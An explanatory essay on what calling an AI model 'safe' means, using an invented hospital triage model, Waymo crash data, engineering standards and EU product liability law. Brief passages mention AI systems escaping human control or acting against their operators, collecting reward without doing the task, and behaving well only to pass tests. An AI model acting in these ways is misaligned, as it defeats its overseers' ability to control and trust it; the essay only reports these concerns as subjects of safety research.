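# What "safe" means for AI models: hazards, liability, tampering and discrimination

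## What the question "is this model safe?" can mean

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field come from several professions and mean different things when they call an AI model safe. Some mean that it will not injure anyone. Others mean that attackers cannot tamper with it, that it does not discriminate, that its maker will not have to pay for its failures, or that it will not help cause a catastrophe. A model can be safe in one of these senses but not in another.

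In this invented example, a hospital buys a model to do triage, the sorting of patients on arrival by how urgently they need care. The model sorts 100,000 patients a year, 80,000 from group A and 20,000 from group B, which could be two ethnic groups. Group A has 8,000 urgent cases and group B has 4,000. The model misses 5% of the urgent cases in A and 10% of those in B, and in both groups it flags as urgent 10% of the patients who could have waited. It replaces nurses who missed 10.5% of the urgent cases in A and 9% in B.

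| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients a year | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Urgent cases | 8,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Urgent cases the nurses missed | 840 | 360 | 1,200 |
| Urgent cases the model misses | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Patients the model flags wrongly | 7,200 | 1,600 | 8,800 |

Compared with the nurses, then, the model misses 400 fewer urgent patients a year. In group B it misses 40 more.

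A safety engineer would ask how long the 800 patients then sit in the waiting room and whether anyone would notice them getting worse. A security tester would ask what someone who set out to corrupt the model could make it do in the worst case, rather than on average. A discrimination lawyer would ask why the model misses urgent patients in group B twice as often as in group A, and whether the hospital could have bought one that did not. An insurer would ask whether the hospital or the company that made the model pays if one of the 800 dies and the family sues. A researcher on catastrophic risk might ignore the triage figures and ask what the underlying model can do outside triage, such as help someone build a weapon or act against the people who run it.

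Alex Stamos, who teaches a Stanford course on online trust and safety, gives his students a similar list. A table in *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026) assigns one key question to each of four communities: "Will AI kill us?", "Is AI discriminating?", "How is AI being misused?" and "How can AI be hacked?" The insurer's concern appears only in a joke he quotes, that "Responsible AI is about not getting sued". The table has no row for safety engineers, who have used the word "safe" longest.

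### The basic terms

A model is the trained program, which takes in data and produces a prediction, a label or text. A system is the model plus whatever puts it to work, though writers differ on how much that includes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed survey of the science, defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. Safety engineers also count the people, the equipment and the setting. The wider sense is more useful for the hospital, because a patient's fate depends on the screen where the flag appears, the doctor who may or may not look at it, and the number of free beds.

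Harm is damage to someone or something, though people dispute which kinds of damage count. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm. If the model misses an urgent patient, that is a hazard, and it leads to harm if the patient deteriorates and nobody acts. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. If one in 40 missed patients comes to serious harm, the model's 800 misses a year lead to 20 serious injuries. If a doctor walks through the waiting room every half hour and this reduces the rate to one in 400, the same 800 misses lead to two serious injuries a year.

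The example uses two kinds of percentage, which have different denominators. The miss rate is the share of true cases that the model fails to flag, which in group B is 400 of 4,000 urgent patients. The false alarm rate is the share of all other cases that the model wrongly flags, which in group B is 1,600 of the 16,000 patients who could have waited. Because most people who come to the hospital are not urgent, even a false alarm rate of 10% means many false alarms. Of the 20,000 patients whom the model flags in a year, 8,800, or 44%, did not need to go first. These patients take up beds and attention, so false alarms can do harm too.

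The 800 misses may not be malfunctions. A model malfunctions when, with no attacker involved, it fails to do what its makers intended or what users could reasonably expect. If the maker promised a model that misses 5% in one group and 10% in the other, the model works as promised. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticizes "equating safety measures with a system meeting its intent", because a system that fully meets its specification can also cause harm.

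Security testers start from a threat model, which *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes as the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. One threat model for the hospital is a patient who wants to jump the queue, has read online which symptoms raise the score, and can only lie about them. Another is a contractor with a grudge who can edit the records from which the model learns. A model may withstand the patient but not the contractor. Researchers on advanced AI use the same phrase for something else, so two people who agree that a hospital needs a threat model may have quite different documents in mind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for the most advanced models, says these researchers' "threat models" resemble what engineers call hazardous events, with the AI system itself as the source of danger.

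### A model alone and a model in use

In the made-up waiting-room example, injuries fell from 20 to two without any change to the model. There is good experimental evidence that a model can perform very differently on its own than when people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had three doctors write ten medical scenarios and agree on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then gave the scenarios directly to three large language models (programs that learn from text and produce it): GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%.

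The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults either to one of the three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Participants with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

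In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out details. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the relevant information. Participants then left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Neither exam-style questions nor simulated patients, played by another language model, predicted how well real people would do.

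These were older models, and the participants were acting out a scenario. A newer model that asks better questions might close much of the gap, but the usual tests would be a poor way to find out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a "preformulation gap" in most medical tests, which give the model a case that someone has already written up and so skip the stage at which a patient has to put a vague complaint into words. Bean and colleagues' 94.9% was a correct measurement of the models but a poor guide to what would happen to people who relied on them. The hospital should keep this in mind when it interprets its own 5% and 10%.

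Some engineers draw a stronger conclusion. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement of people, organisations and technology. Without a context of use, it argues, claims that a component is safe are "merely technical artifice". The AUC in the title is a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another.

That seems about right for the triage model, but too strong for a model that anyone can download. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), other people can run it outside a hospital, without filters or supervision, and the original system no longer protects anybody. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, write that careful filtering of the training data is currently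 the hardest safeguard to remove after release. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen will lack that knowledge in almost any system built from it. It makes sense to call that a safety property of the model, even though it leaves most questions about a given use open.

### Four histories and one word

The engineer, the security tester, the lawyer and the researcher on catastrophic risk draw on traditions that developed largely separately. Safety engineering, the oldest of them as a distinct discipline, developed around machinery, power stations and aircraft. The British nuclear industry began using safety cases more than sixty years ago, according to *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Computer security had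 its own specialists, who were concerned with intruders. When they turned to AI, they applied that concern to new kinds of attack, such as planting false examples in training data.

Research on fairness began with computer programs that were already making decisions about people. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the 2000s, when data-mining researchers were worried about bias. An investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which reported racial inequalities in software for decisions on pretrial detention, spurred the research, as did legal arguments that such software could break discrimination law. By 2017 the field had its own conference.

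The remaining group started from a danger that did not yet exist. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might escape human control and cause human extinction. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned some of these worries into problems that engineers could work on. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list them: avoiding unwanted side effects, preventing systems from collecting their reward without doing the task, supervising work too large or complex for people to check, exploring without causing damage, and handling inputs unlike those in training. This community was the one called "AI safety". As late as 2021 Andrus and colleagues described AI safety, fair machine learning and work on robots that share space with people as three subfields, concerned respectively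 with extinction, inequity and accidents.

That changed after 2022, when chatbots built on large language models reached the general public. Companies and governments wanted advice about AI quickly, and many turned to the field called AI safety. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) observed that major companies were reportedly investing in this young field while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handled harms from existing products. The British government put £100 million into a taskforce on the new models and planned an international AI Safety Summit for November 2023. During the summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said that policy must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity down to threats to individuals, as *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) reports. Two weeks later, a Stanford HAI workshop on sociotechnical AI safety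 brought together safety researchers and fairness researchers. By the following March, the word "safety" covered everything from human extinction to biased algorithms, as *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) noted, and some people disliked the broader meaning.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mixed less than the two fields' vocabulary did. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and only 609 papers (9.5%) used key terms from both. These figures may somewhat overstate the split, since the sorting relies on keyword lists, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists. The split still has practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a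 field's boundaries influence who counts as an expert and who gets to advise politicians, and that people often treat work on bias as marginal to AI safety or outside it.

There is no agreed definition of a safe AI system. Fearnley and Habli write that "no clear consensus has emerged", in practice or in academia. Coldicutt, in *An End-to-End View of AI Safety*, reached the same view after her team went through more than 300 sources for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Casper and colleagues warn in their glossary that other authors use "non-equivalent definitions".

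Whether a case counts as a safety problem can depend on the definition. Suppose a hospital staff member uses the triage system to push a particular patient to the back of the queue. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malfunction or malicious misuse, so this is a safety problem under their definition. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of *unintended* harmful outcomes, so its wording excludes a deliberate act.

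According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), researchers at the US National Science Foundation workshop came with different definitions of safety but agreed that how much harm an action does depends on where it happens. A robot that spills water in a laboratory only makes a puddle, but the same spill in the home of someone who needs help to walk can put that person in hospital.

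## Safety as control of hazards, as with machines

Engineers who work on aircraft, cars and medical devices already have a definition of safety, and some see no need to write a new one for AI. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which is the traditional wording with only the cause added.

The case for treating AI safety as control of hazards is strong. Much of the AI that can injure people is part of something else, such as a car or a hospital queue. A patient left too long in the waiting room is harmed just as much whether a neural network, a tired nurse or a loose cable caused the delay. Engineers start from the injury and work back to whatever might cause it, so their method carries over to new technology fairly easily. It also requires the maker to show that the product is safe enough before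 anyone relies on it. By contrast, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) describe a wider AI market in which competition favours speed over testing in their literature review, *The AI Safety Paradox*. They expect AI in engineered systems to get much closer scrutiny than consumer products do.

The method has helped make commercial flying safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that the chance of a passenger dying on boarding a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and pilot training account for much of the drop, but many of those improvements came about because investigators traced crashes to their causes and regulators then made the industry address them.

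### What the standards mean by safety

The traditional definition of safety comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC (1990) defined it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), the current edition of the same guide, defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Engineers usually cite the guide as Guide 51. It treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, so the new wording barely changes the meaning. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Harm includes damage to people's health, to property or to the environment.

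Guide 51 is for people who write other standards, such as IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, like shutting down a chemical reactor when it overheats. Like the guide, IEC 61508 aims for freedom from unacceptable risk. The draft of its third edition, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, mainly covers systems whose failure could affect people or the environment, though a company may also use it to protect equipment. Engineers must consider deliberate attacks when they list hazards, but separate security standards cover the defences. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how reliable they need to be. At the top grade, a function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours.

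Habli notes that safety engineers counted bodily injury and property damage as harms before they added psychological harm and environmental damage. They traditionally left out discrimination and loss of privacy, which is why some critics find their definition of safety too narrow.

Guide 51 advises against using the word "safe" because the public takes it as a promise that nothing can go wrong. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example. Following this advice, a hospital's contract for a triage model should require that the model miss at most 7% of urgent patients, without using the word "safe".

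### From a list of hazards to a safety case

ISO/IEC's guide sets out a process that engineers repeat until the remaining risk is low enough. They start by identifying the users and the intended use. The triage model might be intended for adults who arrive at one hospital's emergency department, with a nurse entering their symptoms. Engineers also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the supplier did not intend but which predictable human behaviour will produce. For example, a nurse on a busy night might stop looking at patients the model has not flagged, or a manager might switch the model on for children. The maker should plan for both, although neither is sabotage.

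The next step is to list the hazards over the whole life of the system. The obvious one is that the model misses an urgent patient. Others are so many false alarms that they tie up the doctors, a record attached to the wrong patient, an outage on a Saturday night, and an update that changes which patients the model flags.

Engineers then estimate the risk from each hazard. The guide splits likelihood into three parts: how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event happens, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the triage example, 12% of patients are urgent, and the model misses 6.7% of those (800 of 12,000). Suppose one missed patient in 20 comes to serious harm, twice the rate assumed earlier. The likelihood of serious harm is then 0.12 × 0.067 × 0.05, or about 4 patients in 10,000. For the nurses, who missed 10% of urgent patients, it is 6 in 10,000.

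| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients missed in a year | 1,200 | 800 |
| Patients who come to serious harm | 60 | 40 |
| Serious harm per 10,000 patients, everyone | 6 | 4 |
| Serious harm per 10,000 patients, group A | 5.25 | 2.5 |
| Serious harm per 10,000 patients, group B | 9 | 10 |

The last two rows are included because engineers following Guide 51 should consider different groups of users. Reporting only the average would leave this step incomplete.

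If the risk is too high, engineers first change the design if they can, then add guards and protective devices if that is not enough, and rely on warnings and instructions last. A design change tends to keep working, but guards can fail, people can get round them, and people may not read the instructions. In triage, a design change would let the model move patients up the queue but never down. The doctor who walks through the waiting room every half hour is a guard. A banner on the screen saying that the model can miss urgent patients is a warning, which staff will soon stop noticing.

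Each protection may create a new danger, so the engineer returns to the hazard list after adding one. For example, if the maker lowers the model's threshold for flagging patients as urgent, the model will miss fewer urgent patients but raise more false alarms.

Once the remaining risk looks tolerable, the engineer writes the safety case. The main claim might be that the triage system at this hospital causes serious harm to no more than 4 in 10,000 adult patients. Narrower claims support it: the model misses no more than 6.7% of urgent patients, staff see a flag within a minute, and a doctor checks the waiting room every half hour. Each claim needs evidence, such as a trial on the hospital's own patients, and a statement of what the evidence assumes. A reviewer can then challenge a specific claim or its evidence. If the trial left out night shifts, when there may be no doctor free to check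 the waiting room, the main claim does not hold at night.

### How much risk is tolerable

Aviation has the best-known figure for an acceptable failure rate. American and European regulators want each kind of catastrophic failure, normally meaning the loss of the aircraft with people on board, to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Their guidance derives this number from a rough calculation. Large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft might have 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, so they divided the rate for system failures by 100 to set the limit for each kind.

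Nobody can confirm such a figure by test flights, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Manufacturers instead argue for it through analysis, showing that several independent parts would all have to fail at once.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial risk, allows an industrial activity to impose at most a one in 10,000 chance of death per year on a member of the public. It considers a chance of one in a million per year broadly acceptable. Between these two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

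These figures do not transfer to triage, because a chemical plant brings a new danger to the people who live next to it, while a patient with a heart attack is already in danger when she arrives and the queue exists to help her. Someone has to decide whether 4 in 10,000 is tolerable for triage specifically, and the people who decide are mostly not patients. Under ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A regulator may review them, and the hospital makes its own judgement when it buys the device.

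Habli objects to letting technical people alone decide whether a risk is acceptable. The answer depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return, so he wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. In the example, patients might disagree, because the risk halved for group A but rose from 9 to 10 in 10,000 for group B.

Outperforming the nurses is not enough to show that the model is safe, either. If a rival model at the same price missed only 600 patients, or 3 in 10,000, a rate of 4 in 10,000 would be hard to defend. Guide 51 calls for a review of the tolerable level whenever better technology makes an improvement affordable. A model that was safe in this sense when the hospital bought it may therefore stop being safe even if the model itself hasn't changed.

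### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Most of the hazards above involve a part that does its job badly. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, thinks that looking for bad parts misses many modern accidents. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the legs jolted as they unfolded, their sensors registered the jolt as a landing, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres up. Engineers knew that the sensors could give such signals, and the software did what its specification required.

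In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on its picture of what is going on, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the whole system within safe limits, often because a controller's picture is wrong. In her method of analysis, STPA, the analyst checks each control action for four ways it could be dangerous. Here they are for the flag that marks a patient as urgent.

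| How the action can be dangerous | In the triage example |
|---|---|
| It does not happen | The model does not flag a patient with a heart attack |
| It happens when it should not | The model flags so many sprained ankles that the heart attack waits behind them |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The flag appears just after the doctor's round |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The flag clears when the patient goes for a scan, and nobody restores it |

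The model's miss rate and false alarm rate cover only the first two rows. Even if a hospital bought a model that made no errors, patients could still die in the ways described in the other two.

A driverless car had an accident of this kind in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that the robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which pulling over is usually right.

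The drawback of STPA is that it produces no probabilities. Leveson doubts that anyone can assign a meaningful probability to a software error, but without one, nobody can check whether the risk is below a tolerable level. The hospital can use her method to find hazards that the error rates leave out, and then count how often each one happens.

### The measured case: Waymo

The best evidence that a system with learned parts can be physically safe comes from driverless taxis. Waymo runs them in several American cities and publishes an ongoing comparison with human drivers. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, and count the crashes it must report to the federal road safety agency. The human benchmark uses police crash records and mileage data for the same areas. It excludes freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars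 drive most, and corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, while Waymo had about three. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be some 74% lower.

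The company chose the methods, so an independent check is very useful. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. They started with 977 incidents that operators of driverless cars had reported between July 2021 and December 2024, and excluded those that were not real crashes, did not happen on a public road or did not involve the automation. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Its rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

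The two studies find similar overall reductions in injuries but differ on how often human drivers crash. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and weights the figure towards the streets its cars use, while the institute counts police reports across the whole urban area. Waymo also counts more injury crashes involving its own cars, because it includes minor ones that the institute left out. The reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 90% by Waymo's method and about 76% by the institute's. For all police-reportable crashes there, the institute found a reduction of only 35%.

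Critics have other complaints about the benchmark. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that most of the driving had been on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University noted that robotaxis sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. A robotaxi that carries one passenger half the time and nobody the other half has, on average, a third as many occupants as an ordinary taxi with a driver and the same passengers. In the institute's sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Empty cars must explain some of the difference in injuries, but probably not most of it, because airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo, fell by as much as injuries did.

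By January 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles. Two crashes are far too few to compare the rates. At the national average, even 271 million miles would bring only three or four deaths. Waymo accepts that it cannot yet draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone, and Koopman thinks doing so will take about two billion miles.

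A safety comparison also depends on which human drivers are the benchmark. Average crash rates include people who drive drunk or while looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than people's does not make a driverless service "safe", because the benchmark measures how people drive, not how well they could. Koopman would use a "careful and competent" driver instead. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies this to a crash in Santa Monica, where a Waymo hit a child near a school at drop-off time. Waymo compares its car's reactions with those of an always-attentive driver. Koopman's careful driver would already have slowed down on seeing the double-parked cars and the crossing guard. Professional drivers would be another possible benchmark, but the data are poor. Researchers who compared Waymo with New York's for-hire fleet have retracted their safety analysis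 because of discrepancies in the city's figures, according to an editor's note on Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* (2026).

On the streets where it has driven, then, Waymo very probably injures fewer people per mile than the average driver would. This finding covers the whole system, including the remote staff who advise the cars when they get stuck, but it does not extend to other companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that those companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crash that driverless cars and people have, covering all the companies that file reports, but this comparison does not show how often they crash.

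Before each software release, Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough through a safety case meant to show the "absence of unreasonable risk". It uses the crash figures only as a check afterwards.

### Where the analogy is weakest

An engineer can specify the pressure at which a valve must open and then test whether it does, but nobody can write down everything that makes a patient urgent, or every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian, which is why developers train a model. Habli calls this gap between what people want and what they specify "under-specificity". He notes that developers often fill it by comparing the model with past clinicians, who may be a poor guide to a new situation.

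The usual reply is to specify the system and its surroundings instead. A manufacturer can require that the car never hits a pedestrian at under 30 miles per hour in daylight, and keep it off the road in snow, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. An existing car industry standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from functions that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on it for AI. It covers how to derive requirements for a learned component from those for the vehicle, how to specify and check the training data, how to argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, and how to monitor the component in use. This makes the gap manageable, though no list of required training data will cover every unusual event on the road.

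Learned models are also opaque. An engineer can take apart a valve that sticks and find out why, but when the triage model misses a patient, there may be no explanation that anyone can act on, and so no good way to predict the next miss. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers one way around this, which is to put a conventional safety function around equipment that AI controls. For example, the hospital could have a rule that anyone with a blood oxygen level below 90% goes to the front, whatever the model's score. Engineers can test such a rule completely, but it will only catch dangers that somebody thought to write down. The hospital still needs the model because rules can't find every urgent patient.

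Correlated failure is a harder problem, because aviation's one-in-a-billion failure rate depends on backups failing independently. Suppose two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours and either can do the job alone. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. If 1% of failures hit both at once, that becomes about once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often. Two copies of a model share all their blind spots, so adding a second copy as a backup makes the system almost no safer.

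The same applies to a model and a nurse, and someone has to measure to what degree. Suppose the hospital treats a patient as urgent if either of them flags her. The nurses miss 10% of urgent patients and the model misses 6.7%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 80 of the 12,000 urgent patients a year, and four people will come to serious harm. If both misjudge the same vague complaints, they could miss as many as 800 patients, the same number as the model alone.

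Correlation also means that many cars can fail at once. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymos stopped in place and blocked junctions across the city, as Zipper reports. That month Waymo also recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses, a fault that a thousand human drivers would not all have developed together. The compensating advantage is that one update can correct every car. But each update makes the past record a weaker guide to the future, and Koopman would like companies to "reset the odometer" after a major one.

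The method starts by defining what a system will be used for, which is difficult with general-purpose models. If the hospital does its triage with a large language model, the developer has probably not defined any use to analyse, and Habli thinks that developers often avoid this on purpose. The hospital can define the use itself and test the model on its own patients, but it will usually not have access to the model or its training data, which it would need to estimate properly how likely a harm is. Coldicutt and colleagues question whether reliable assurance is possible at all for systems that give different answers to the same question, make things up, and in some cases behave well in order to pass a test. Analysing the hospital's use also does not address the danger that the same model helps somebody build a weapon. That would take a safety case for the model in all its uses. The UK AI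 Security Institute, which Coldicutt and colleagues quote, considered it "not yet possible to build full safety cases" for models much more advanced than today's.

Standards bodies have begun to accommodate AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentioned it mainly to advise against using it to correct faults in the more critical systems. IEC closed voting on the third edition on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date. The new edition relies on three classes of AI software from TR 5469. Engineers can develop and check class I software with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, which are available, but nobody has yet identified suitable methods for class III. The draft that BSI published for comment applies to class I as it stands, and to class II together with further requirements from TS 22440, the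 successor to TR 5469. TS 22440 was still incomplete in April 2026, when its part on worked examples was at the ISO/IEC committee-draft stage. The BSI draft leaves out class III software, which would probably include large general-purpose language models, although engineers can apply the draft's reliability grades to the hardware that runs it.

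## Safety as avoiding malfunction and the liability for it

In practice, courts, insurers and many companies ask who pays if a product hurts somebody. By this standard, a product is safe enough if a court would excuse its remaining failures. A lawyer who calls her hospital's triage model safe may well expect it to injure some patients. She means that the hospital could defend in court its decision to buy the model and the way its staff used it.

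There is a good argument for treating safety as a matter of liability. The companies that make and run a system usually know much more than a regulator about what can go wrong with it and what a precaution would cost. If they have to pay for harm they could have prevented, they have a reason to prevent it, and nobody needs to define "safe" in advance. Courts can also judge products that did not exist when the legislature last wrote a rule. Unlike an engineering standard, liability compensates the injured person.

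A company is liable for negligence if its failure to take reasonable care causes harm, but under strict liability it pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful.

### What reasonable care costs

The best-known account of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Under his test, the owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have kept someone on board during working hours.

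The engineers estimate that the triage model leads to serious harm for 40 patients a year. The hospital could have a nurse recheck the 80,000 patients the model does not flag, which would cost $1 million a year and prevent 10 of the injuries. If each injury costs $300,000, the check prevents $3 million in losses, so a hospital that omits it is negligent. A third check would catch fewer patients, because the first two would already have caught the easier cases.

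| Precaution | Cost a year | Injuries prevented | Loss avoided | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second check | $1 million | 10 | $3 million | Yes |
| Third check | $1 million | 2 | $600,000 | No |

Once the hospital pays for the second check, it has taken reasonable care under this formula, but 30 patients a year are still seriously harmed and would have to bear their own losses.

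Courts seldom do this calculation. Judges usually tell American juries to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and in medical cases the question is mostly what competent professionals do. If hardly any hospital double-checks its triage model, a hospital that skips the check may win its case even though the formula would find it negligent. The formula also has a problem of its own, because L includes compensation for lost earnings, which is lower for people who earn less. If group B is poorer than group A, an injury in group B therefore produces a smaller L and justifies a smaller precaution.

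### Whether beating the nurses is a defence

Strict liability moves the cost of the remaining injuries from the patients to the company. If one company both makes and runs the model and has to pay for every serious injury, it pays $12 million a year without the second check. With the check, it pays $1 million for the nurses and $9 million for 30 injuries, so it buys the second check but still not the third. The company takes the same precautions as under negligence, but the 30 patients get compensation. It can recover that money by charging $90 more for each patient it sorts. The court no longer has to work out what each precaution would have cost.

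In practice, the injured patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The maker will reply that its model harms 40 people a year, while the nurses harmed 60.

The fall in injuries from 60 to 40 is not by itself a defence, because the patient is suing over her own injury and the court does not offset it against the 20 injuries that were avoided. If the model and the nurses make unrelated mistakes, the nurses would have caught about 720 of the 800 urgent patients whom the model misses, so about 36 of the 40 injured patients would probably have been fine under the old arrangement. The many other patients whom the model saved from injury have no reason to sue.

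The comparison with the nurses still supports the hospital's claim that replacing them was reasonable, and it may persuade a court that the model was as safe as anyone could expect. But it does not excuse leaving out the second check, because under Hand's formula a court compares the model with the check to the model without it.

### The new European rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024) replaces rules from 1985 with a version of strict liability written with software in mind. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The old rules still cover earlier products, but an earlier product can count as new if an update is large enough to change its risks.

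Software is now a product, whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. A company that provides an AI system is its manufacturer. A hospital is also a manufacturer if it builds a model for its own use or retrains one so heavily that its risks change. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product, and free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

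A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The test is based on what the public at large may expect, rather than on the hopes of any one person. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, and any safety-related cybersecurity requirements. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by inattentive users. A manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

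The triage model can therefore be defective even if it works exactly as its maker promised. Judges must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so, and a triage model is arguably such a product. A patient from group B would have a better argument than one from group A, since the model misses more urgent patients in group B than the nurses did. However, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a competing model with only 600 misses would matter less to a European judge than to a safety engineer.

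The directive covers a short list of losses, and only when they happen to people, not companies.

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A missed patient dies or is left disabled | Yes |
| A missed patient develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| A faulty update wipes a patient's own health diary, with no free way to restore it | Yes |
| The model misses patients in group B twice as often, but nobody comes to harm | No |
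| The system leaks patients' records | No |
| The hospital loses income during an outage | No |

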